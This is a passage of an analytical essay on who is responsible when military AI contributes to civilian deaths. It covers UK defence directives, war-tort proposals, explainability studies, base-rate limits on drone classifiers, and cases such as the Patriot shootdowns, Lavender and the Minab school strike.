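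- Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO, who must create suitable roles with clearly defined responsibilities.
- Each project starts with an ethical risk assessment. The risk that remains after safeguards determines who approves the project. The organisation itself can approve minor and moderate risks, and major ones go to a central body. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to a minister.
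- Developers must record where their data came from and supply each model with a statement of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.
- Suppliers must demonstrate their competence and justify their confidence in any software they took from others.
- When a system passes from development into use, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper arrangements for accountability. The incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk.
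- Users must monitor the system in service and stop using it if it behaves outside acceptable limits.

The handover rule is especially useful because knowledge often gets lost when a system changes hands. If a procurement office had concealed the convoy drones' error rates, the rule would help investigators identify who should have asked for them and who should have disclosed them. The directive also covers object-recognition software used for reconnaissance, so it would apply to the convoy drones if they were British, even though they were unarmed.

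The ministry describes the directive as partly an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It also acknowledges that engineers often cannot trace a requirement to the part of machine-learning software that fulfils it. The paperwork, like Filler's logs, would therefore not show why an individual error occurred.

A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) listed 17 organisations with a RAISO but described the work as being at a "formative stage". It also said that RAISOs are not responsible for technical delivery, for assuring individual systems or for their direct use in operations. A RAISO would answer for whether the organisation had a working process, but not for the drones themselves, which would be other people's responsibility. Relatives who asked to meet the responsible officer might therefore meet someone whose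 main job had been to make sure that responsibilities were assigned to others.

### Does shared responsibility become nobody's?

When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done too little to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 2018, a chart in the UN talks on autonomous weapons showed points of human involvement throughout a weapon's life. Holland Michel replied that having more such points may make it harder to work out who is responsible.

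The drones' testers might find a modest rate of mislabelled lorries and accept it because pilots will see the pictures. The cockpit designers might then leave out the pictures to save space, having heard that the labels passed their tests. The trainers might in turn drop the lesson on doubtful labels because pilots would have no pictures to examine. Each group would have a reason for its decision, but together they would have produced a team that cannot recognise refugees.

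The usual reply is to assign each party's share of responsibility beforehand. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes that legal, technical and operational authorities sign repeated reviews of every military AI system. The system's data and logs would also contain a "responsibility matrix" linking each layer of work to identifiable people or teams with the power to act. Years later, an investigator could look up who had accepted the test results and on what terms.

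These shares are tasks, so, as in the chain of responsibility, one person's share doesn't reduce another's. They also avoid the "blank check" problem, because each person agrees to do something and not only to take the blame. A tester who agrees to test how the drones respond to civilian convoys and then skips the test has done wrong, whether or not anybody dies.

A matrix could still miss the fault in the cockpit example, because it arose between the tasks. Somebody also has to be responsible for how the parts fit together. JSP 936 partly meets this need by requiring a statement of who is ultimately responsible for each agreed use, and a new check when the use changes. That person needs the authority to stop the project, because otherwise the army has only named someone to blame for failures they could not prevent.

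Makers are harder to hold responsible than officers. International humanitarian law is mainly addressed to states and the people who fight, so a ministry has to create many of a supplier's duties by contract. Victims may also be unable to sue the supplier. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims because the attack was a wartime combat activity.

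### War torts and state responsibility

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the state should pay compensation for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by autonomous weapons, without proof of individual fault. Such a weapon might sink a cruise ship although nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, so there might be nobody to convict of a war crime. Crootof compared autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents encouraged the growth of modern tort law, under which people can claim compensation for civil wrongs.

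Space law offers a precedent. A 1972 treaty requires a state to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, however careful its engineers were. Crootof similarly argues that a state that benefits from a dangerous and unpredictable technology should bear its costs. The prospect of paying would also give the state a reason to buy safer weapons.

Under the existing law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible without any individual being guilty, but a claimant has to show that the state broke an international obligation. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that responsibility can arise before deployment, when a state develops or buys the technology. A state in breach must stop the wrongful conduct, offer suitable assurances that it won't happen again, and make reparation.

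A breach is hard to prove. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, but on the usual view an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law. The refugees' relatives would need evidence that the armed forces had neglected a precaution, and most of that evidence would be secret or hard to interpret. Also, states normally bring international claims against other states, and individuals rarely have a court they can go to. Refugees may have fled the only government that could claim on their behalf.

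Victims therefore often depend on what a state chooses to offer. After Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. American forces offered about $6,000 for each person killed in the Kunduz hospital attack.

War torts would give families a right to payment instead of leaving it to the state's discretion, and the state could not avoid paying by blaming a contractor. But Crootof's 2016 proposal would probably not help the convoy victims, because the pilot, not an autonomous weapon, fired on them, and a reasonable mistake might not count as a violation. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, proposed a broader scheme that would cover the convoy, because states would pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war.

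Neither version would identify who was at fault for the deaths or put anyone on trial. A no-fault scheme might lead to less explanation, since a state that has to pay whatever the cause has less reason to disclose it. A rich state could also treat the payments as a running cost. For the victims' families to find out what happened, either scheme would also need to include a duty to investigate. Both schemes remain proposals, and the states that use the most force would have the most to lose by accepting them.

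### The verdict on the convoy

On this view, an investigator should trace the causes of an attack back past the commander. Suppose the training pictures included thousands of army columns but hardly any refugees. JSP 936 tells developers to consider giving rare cases extra weight in the data so that the software learns to recognise them. A data team that ignored this would share the blame, as would testers who never tried the software on a refugee convoy.

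If the testers did find the problem, blame depends on who received their warning. A procurement official who left it out of the file would bear much of the blame, and a commander who could not have discovered it would bear little, but would still have to explain to superiors what happened. If the commander received the warning and flew the mission without a further check, the commander would be fully at fault for that decision. The poor training data would not reduce that fault, though it would still count against the people who chose the data.

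The records might instead show reasonable care at every stage. Nobody would then be guilty, even if responsibility were shared more widely, and the families' claim would be against the state, under a scheme like Crootof's later one if states ever adopt it. The people in charge of the drones would also have to change the training data and the tests before flying them again. If they did not, and the drones mislabelled a second refugee convoy, they could no longer say that nobody had known about the problem.

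## Can a commander foresee what an opaque machine will do?

Much of the disagreement between the five views is about what a commander can know before a mission. The convoy commander's decision to rely on the drones is fairly easy to fault if the commander could have foreseen that they might label refugees' lorries as military, but the case for blame is much weaker if nobody could have foreseen it.

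Knowing what the drones will do can mean understanding how their software computes a label, knowing how often the labels were right in tests, or being able to say how the drones will behave over this road today. These can come apart. An engineer may understand the computation and know nothing about the road, while a pilot who has flown with the drones for a year may predict their mistakes well without knowing any of the mathematics. The views require different kinds of knowledge:

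| View | How the system computes | How it behaves in tests | How it will behave here today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders answer for every weapon | Not needed | Not needed for Kraska's duty to answer; Filler requires it before use | Filler requires enough to rely on the system in this setting |
| A machine can be commanded like a subordinate | Not needed, though Devitt wants the commander to know the machine in detail | Needed to set sensible limits | Needed for the situations the orders cover |
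| Responsibility depends on how the team is built | Not needed if someone understands what the system can do | Needed | Needed as far as reasonable effort allows |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed | Its absence is part of Matthias's case for a gap | Enough for Simpson and Müller if the system met its standard and stayed within its approved conditions | Matthias requires enough to count as control |
| Makers, buyers and the state share responsibility | Mainly the designers' job | Mainly the testers' job | Mainly the commander's job |

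Under all of these views, a commander can be responsible for a machine without being able to follow its computation. Technical opacity therefore excuses a commander only if it also prevents a useful forecast of what the machine will do.

### Why learned software is hard to follow

A learned system gets its rules from training, so people cannot find them by reading its code as they can with rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes, and it can use any pattern in the data that does so. If most of the army lorries in the training pictures stood on muddy tracks, the network may treat mud as evidence of an army lorry, although no engineer intended it. Engineers cannot simply look up the pattern afterwards, because each label the network assigns depends on a great many numbers and each number affects many labels.

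Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes software that is too large for people to read from learned systems that even their designers cannot fully follow. He also points out that many autonomous weapons are not opaque. An anti-radiation missile, for example, flies towards the source of a radar signal. A soldier who knows when that works and when it fails can use the missile responsibly without being able to explain its circuits.

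### What an explanation gives its user

Explanation tools are meant to make opaque systems easier to understand. A common kind produces a heatmap showing how much each part of the input affected the output. If the software labels a lorry as military, the heatmap might highlight the canvas cover. The pilot would then know which part of the picture influenced the label, but not why canvas counted as military. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same picture of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence for a flute.

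*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate heatmaps help people predict an AI's decisions. The study showed 200 people line graphs, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether the line contained a short peak or a short dip. A heatmap marked the part of the line that supposedly mattered. Depending on the participant, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new graphs.

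People with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those whose heatmaps were 85% correct averaged 62.5%, those with 70% correct averaged 54%, and those with 55% correct averaged 52.5%. The difference between the top two groups was too small for a firm conclusion. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people did little better than guess. People's sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they did, since 40% of those in the 70% group said they understood how it worked.

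Conversely, 11 of the 23 people who had perfect heatmaps and scored at least 80% could not correctly describe the rule the AI used. This fits the idea that someone can learn to predict a machine without understanding it. But the simulated AI never put a graph in the wrong class, so the experiment measured only how well people predicted correct decisions. To foresee an error, a person must also know the right answer, which the convoy pilot did not know.

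Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested written explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some persuasive but irrelevant explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth still count the small overall gain in the explanations' favour. For a pilot, though, an explanation that greatly raises confidence but barely improves accuracy could be worse than none.

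Neither experiment involved soldiers, weapons or combat, so their figures do not apply to a cockpit. Better evidence is scarce. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), written with US defence funding, found that almost no papers on explainable AI test explainability with people. The studies that do involve people have conflicting results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites some in which explanations made people more accurate, and others in which people relied more on an AI that was wrong. To claim that its explanation display lets commanders foresee what a machine will do, an army would have to test that display with its own people.

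### Handlers and hidden intentions

Wood thinks that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. Once a machine is operating without contact, nobody can read its explanations. An explanation before launch would have to list every factor that might affect the machine's decisions, including light, temperature and the angle of approach. A complete list would be too long to use, and shortening it would make it unreliable. If a person does supervise the machine, a brief explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes time that soldiers in combat rarely have. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and conclude that anyone with general training can use any explainable system.

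Wood would rather give each system a handler, as armies do with combat dogs. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing in the hope of food and sniffing when food is definitely there. A stranger with a written guide to the six kinds would struggle to tell them apart, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might be better than a handler at explaining dogs' behavior but worse at predicting what the handler's own dog will do.

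The analogy is a good reason to value experience with a particular machine, but Wood offers no measurements of how well handlers predict software. Unlike dogs, a hundred drones can run the same software, so a handler who discovers one drone's weakness has probably discovered it for all of them. But an update can change them all overnight, and cheap drones may not survive long enough for anyone to learn how they behave.

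Wood's argument is mostly about people using a machine in action. A commander has more time, and can benefit from explanations that only the testers see. If heatmaps had shown that the drones treated mud as a sign of an army, the testers could have tried the drones on muddy civilian lorries and reported the error rate. The commander would have had a warning in plain words days before the flight.

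The neuroscientist Uri Maoz is more pessimistic in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), an essay in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review. He considers it an illusion that people can intervene effectively in a war run with AI, because nobody fully understands the AI's inner workings. People approve an action without being able to know the machine's goal, a problem he calls an "intention gap". Suppose that planning software recommends an attack on an ammunition lorry as it crosses a bridge. The officer approves because the lorry is a military target. The software may have ranked it above other lorries because the wreck would block the bridge, which is also a village's only way out. If so, the officer would have approved the attack without knowing why the software recommended it.

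This is a serious problem for software that plans. It is less relevant to the convoy drones, which only sorted vehicles and misread what was in front of them. Even with planning software, testers can learn a good deal from how it behaves. They could present the same lorry on the bridge and on an open road, and see whether the software ranked it differently. But testers check only for the side effects they think of, and an officer who relies on their results has the same blind spots.

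A forum reply to Maoz, *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, discusses a strike on a school during a US military campaign in which AI tools helped process intelligence. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence that did not show the building had long been a school. Publicly available satellite pictures showed a sports field next to it. The use of AI tools in the campaign does not prove that they selected the school. If the investigation was right, someone could have caught the mistake by looking at a recent picture, regardless of how the software worked.

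### From a test result to a forecast

Tests let people forecast a machine's behaviour without following its computation. Wood points out that nobody knows in advance exactly what even a fully predictable computer will do, because nobody knows what it will encounter. People can still know what it will do in a particular situation. For a learned system, the forecast is usually a rate, and a commander who wants to use it has to know what the testers measured.

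Suppose testers show the convoy drones 500 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones. The drones correctly label 95% of each group, so the testers report 95% accuracy. The commander then sends the drones over a road where refugees are moving and only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military.

| | Test range | Refugee road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Military vehicles labelled "military" | 475 | 19 |
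| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled "military" | 25 | 49 |
| Share of "military" labels that are correct | 95% | 28% |

The software works exactly as well on the road as it did in the test. But 49 of its 68 "military" labels are now wrong, because there are so many more civilian vehicles to mislabel. In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the rate at which the drones label military vehicles correctly, and *f* the rate at which they label civilian vehicles as military, then

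share of "military" labels that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For 95% of the labels to be correct on this road, the drones could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in 1,000, instead of one in 20. Even if the drones made no mistakes, testers would have to show them about 3,000 civilian vehicles to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that. Showing them 3,000 pictures of the same 30 lorries would not be enough.

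The mix also explains why opacity can matter more in one setting than another. Wood is not very worried about opaque software that flies fighters in close air combat, where he thinks targeting mistakes are far less likely.

The ten lorries in a refugee convoy may have the same covers and the same dust on them, so whatever causes the drones to mislabel one is likely to affect the rest. The chance of mislabelling all ten is therefore probably much higher than it would be if the errors were independent, which is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A pilot who treats ten matching labels as ten independent confirmations is badly mistaken, and a second drone with the same software may add little unless it sees something the first one couldn't.

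The commander can't tell from this which lorry the drones will misidentify, but an artillery officer doesn't know which shell will fall short either. Given an error rate for civilian vehicles and a rough idea of the traffic, the convoy commander could have foreseen that most of the "military" labels on a road full of refugees would be wrong. The testers had to supply the error rate, but the commander was better placed than anyone to know that refugees were on the road.

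### Where the forecast fails

The calculation assumes that the drones mislabel civilian lorries as often on the road as on the test range. The rates may differ, because testers cannot reproduce every object from every angle in every kind of weather. If dust doubled the error rate for civilian vehicles to 10%, the drones would label 98 of them as military, and only 16% of the "military" labels would be correct. A commander can partly guard against this by comparing the day's conditions with those in the test report and ordering a visual check if they differ greatly. This works for differences people notice, such as dust or snow, but a learned system may also be sensitive to something nobody thought to record, such as a new kind of tarpaulin from an aid agency.

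An enemy makes an opaque machine harder to predict by deliberately choosing the conditions it faces. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that opponents can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an AI system observes. A test result is an average over the cases the testers tried, but an enemy looks for the case the system handles worst and repeats it. If enemy soldiers learned that the drones ignored lorries with mattresses on the roof, they would start carrying mattresses. The commander might then tell the engineers to stop the drones from treating mattresses as a sign of civilians, which would put refugees in more danger. Testing the system against people who try to fool it helps, but it can't cover tricks nobody has invented yet.

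Most current AI systems are static, meaning they stop learning before they enter service. Areej is mainly concerned with continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after deployment. Like Matthias, she warns that this makes earlier tests a poorer guide to the system's behaviour. Suppose the convoy drones treated every attack by a pilot as proof that the label had been correct. After one mistaken attack on covered lorries, the software would be slightly more likely to label covered lorries as military, which could lead to another mistaken attack. The commander would have only the original test report, which described an earlier version of the software.

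Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far continual learning undermines foresight. Wood sets it aside because he thinks it can make a system much harder to predict. He reports that McFarland and Assaad, who examined the legal review of such weapons in 2023, concluded that continual learning calls for much stricter review but does not make a weapon inherently unpredictable or illegal. An army could let the drones collect data in the field but install the changes only after testing them. That would turn continual learning into a series of ordinary updates, each with its own test report, though the drones would adapt more slowly.

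Commanders also need to keep track of ordinary updates. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that military institutions developed around hardware that changed little, whereas new software or a new sensor may greatly expand what a drone can do within a week. A commander who trusts the drones because of last month's flights should ask whether their software has changed since then.

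### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Two reports in 2026 described drones that attacked without a human operator. The earlier one, published on 10 June, described an event from about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". He said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and observers concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

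The only thing confirmed is that Kokhanovskyy made the claim. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal points out that Ukraine officially has no systems that select and attack targets without a person. Nobody watched the attacks, so the link between the drones and the deaths is inferred from what the piloted drones found later, in an area where many other weapons were in use.

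If the account is true, the people who launched the drones could have known the area and the kind of behaviour to expect. Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." Taken literally, this makes the drones easy to predict. The launchers needed to know who would be in the area, including civilians, wounded soldiers and their own side, but not how the software recognised a soldier. The remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes don't cover whether anyone had checked who was there, or how often the software made mistakes in earlier tests.

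It is also harder to forecast how a weapon without a communications link will behave on its next mission. Small Wars Journal warns that such drones may leave no operator logs or video. Piloted drones can find a destroyed truck afterward, but they can't show what the attacking drone saw or whether it passed over a better target. An army could therefore use the weapon many times and still have a poor record of its errors.

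### A drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) attributes the following account to Ukrainian officials and drone experts. Human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was near, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone hit a wall and exploded.

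The evidence that the drones were autonomous is stronger than in the Chasiv Yar report, because investigators had wreckage to examine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the about six that flew that day transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain pictures and the code for recognising targets.

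Some of this has independent support. *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, for what its computer contained. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) accordingly reports only that experts believe no human was in the loop. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but by itself it does not show how the software chose a target, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a link.

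It's also unclear whether the software ever chose a target on this flight, because the drone crashed on the way. The people who launched it probably could not have predicted that it would hit that wall. But even without knowing how a neural network recognises a propane tank, they could easily have predicted that a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city might kill people there, whether or not it found the tanks.

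Nobody has publicly identified the officer who ordered the flight. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports a preliminary Ukrainian assessment that Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade is the main operator of the AI version, but this does not establish who launched this drone. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the Russians had been aiming these drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres to test them. If they are right, an inquiry should begin with whoever chose petrol stations for the tests.

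Areej cites both reports as signs that people are handing over parts of the decision to attack, but she acknowledges that neither involved a weapon that learned in the field. The reports are weak evidence that opacity prevents foresight. According to the published accounts, the main danger in each case came from where people sent the drones and what they set them to look for. The convoy commander had a harder prediction to make, because the drones' labels were supposed to keep the pilot from attacking civilians, and wrong labels could lead the pilot to attack them without anyone intending it.

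## Do the people in the team still make the decision?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system mistook two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, for enemy missiles and shot them down. In both cases, people were in charge of the decision to fire. The five views disagree about how to describe such an event. On Kraska's view, soldiers used a weapon and their commanders are responsible for it. Sparrow and Henschke would suspect that the software had in effect made the decision and the soldiers had carried it out. The convoy pilot, who attacked what the drones had labelled, was in much the same position as a Patriot crew.

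### A minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent out the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

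Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, describes it as automated with a human override. In this case, the computer classified the aircraft and the crew launched the missile. The British investigators list "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, by which they mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider view of which aircraft were flying where.

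The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which were in place long before the crew saw the symbol. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

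*Lessons learned*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, reports that the officer with authority to fire had no other source of information and depended entirely on the system's recommendation. The officer could have refused to fire, but that would have meant risking the crew's lives by going against the only evidence on the screen.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak confirmation, as matching labels from drones that run the same software would be. According to a press report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters ordered only that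 the launchers be made ready, and that the system, which was in an automatic mode, fired once they were. If he is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment, and the important decision was to leave the system in that mode.

### Who answered for the Patriot shootdowns?

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British summary does not blame any individual. In the F/A-18 case, NBC News reports that investigators found violations of the launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*.

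Both batteries had commanders, so the duty to answer that Kraska describes existed throughout. But the published record does not show that any commander had to justify the broad criteria, the missing equipment or the training. Superiors may have held someone to account privately, but relatives of the dead would have no way of knowing.

The Army studied what had gone wrong between Patriot crews and their machines. The general in charge of air defence was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, and a research team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) drew on more than 35 years of work on such systems. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully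 automated system". It also reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war shot down allied aircraft. That proportion is alarming, but it doesn't count the times crews recognised a false alarm and held their fire, which would show how much influence they had.

Human influence can also make things worse. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, considers the Patriot cases alongside the *Vincennes*' destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. The *Vincennes*' computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew plainly made the decision, and made it badly. We can't blame somebody for a decision without showing that they had real influence over it. But protecting passengers or refugees depends on the decision being right, and more human influence doesn't guarantee that.

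### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be and recorded who switched.

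People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to taking its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence.

This should worry an army that plans to give its operators a two-day course, because people who know a little about the machine may trust it before they understand how it fails. But the experiment compared different people and didn't follow anyone through training, so it doesn't show that a course would have that effect. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Switching to the machine's answer is often sensible because the advice may be correct, so the rate of switching measures how much people relied on the machine, not how often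 they were wrong.

### Whether people feel that they decided

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling that an action and its results are one's own. People may give flattering answers if asked about it directly, so Emilie Caspar and her colleagues measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the length of the gap. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they act voluntarily, so the researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

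In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), participants could take money from another person or give that person an electric shock. They judged the gap between their keypress and the tone that followed as longer when an experimenter ordered them to act than when they chose freely, a sign of a weaker sense of agency. *Only Giving Orders?* (2018) extended the method to people who give the orders, and they also showed a weaker sense of agency when they told someone else to act than when they acted themselves. It seems that an order can leave neither person feeling that they fully caused the harm.

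In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar and another group of colleagues ran two experiments in which participants could earn money by having someone else receive a painful shock. In one, brain scans showed less activity in regions linked to empathy when participants gave or relayed an order than when they delivered the shock themselves. In the other, either a person or a robot carried out the order. Commanders, who made the choice, and intermediaries, who only relayed it, did not differ in their sense of agency with either the person or the robot.

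This experiment gives no evidence that commanders have a stronger sense of having caused an attack than the staff who forward their orders, or that commanders lose more of that sense when a robot replaces a human subordinate. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and volunteers who give shocks in a laboratory are in a very different situation from officers at war. Researchers also dispute the measure, because merely believing that one event caused another makes people judge the time between them as shorter.

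*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by Adriana Salatino and colleagues, describes a study closer to the convoy case. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards caution. In the morally difficult situations, their choices shifted towards the AI's advice. They rated themselves as less responsible when they worked with either AI, but the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult situations.

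So a cadet's stated responsibility and the estimated gap can support opposite conclusions, and it would be rash to base a rule for commanders on either. The change in the cadets' choices is more important, because it shows that advice can shift a decision that is formally still the person's. It doesn't show that the cadets were unable to resist the advice. People influence one another's decisions all the time, and we still hold an adult responsible for acting on bad advice if they had a fair chance to see that it was bad.

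Feeling responsible also depends on what a profession teaches. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team indicated that the enemy was close, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, although he had relied on other people's reports about as heavily as the convoy pilot relied on the drones. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between those reports might have helped him, but he opposes letting software make the decision.

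### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long a person spends approving a machine's recommendation comes from *'Lavender'*, an article by Yuval Abraham in *+972* magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about software that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

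The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

These accounts conflict over what the software did, but less directly over the 20 seconds, because a rule that requires an independent examination doesn't show how long the examinations took. The testimony of six anonymous officers can't show what happened in every unit, and Abraham's readers can't check it against the records. No published inquiry appears to have settled the matter, but an opinion article in The Cipher Brief treats the rubber-stamping of targets in Gaza as something observers have established.

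If the officers' figures are right, about 100 of every 1,000 people the software marked would be mistakes, and a check that the target was male would let through nearly all the men among those 100. An officer who approved the whole list would formally have made 1,000 decisions but learned almost nothing about whether any of the people were militants. If commanders knew their staff worked this way, it was the commanders who decided to attack people because the software had marked them.

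### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. This is the attack mentioned in the reply to Maoz. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

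American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. They used Palantir's decision-support system, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, and intercepted communications. It also identified which unit could best strike a target and drew up ways to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

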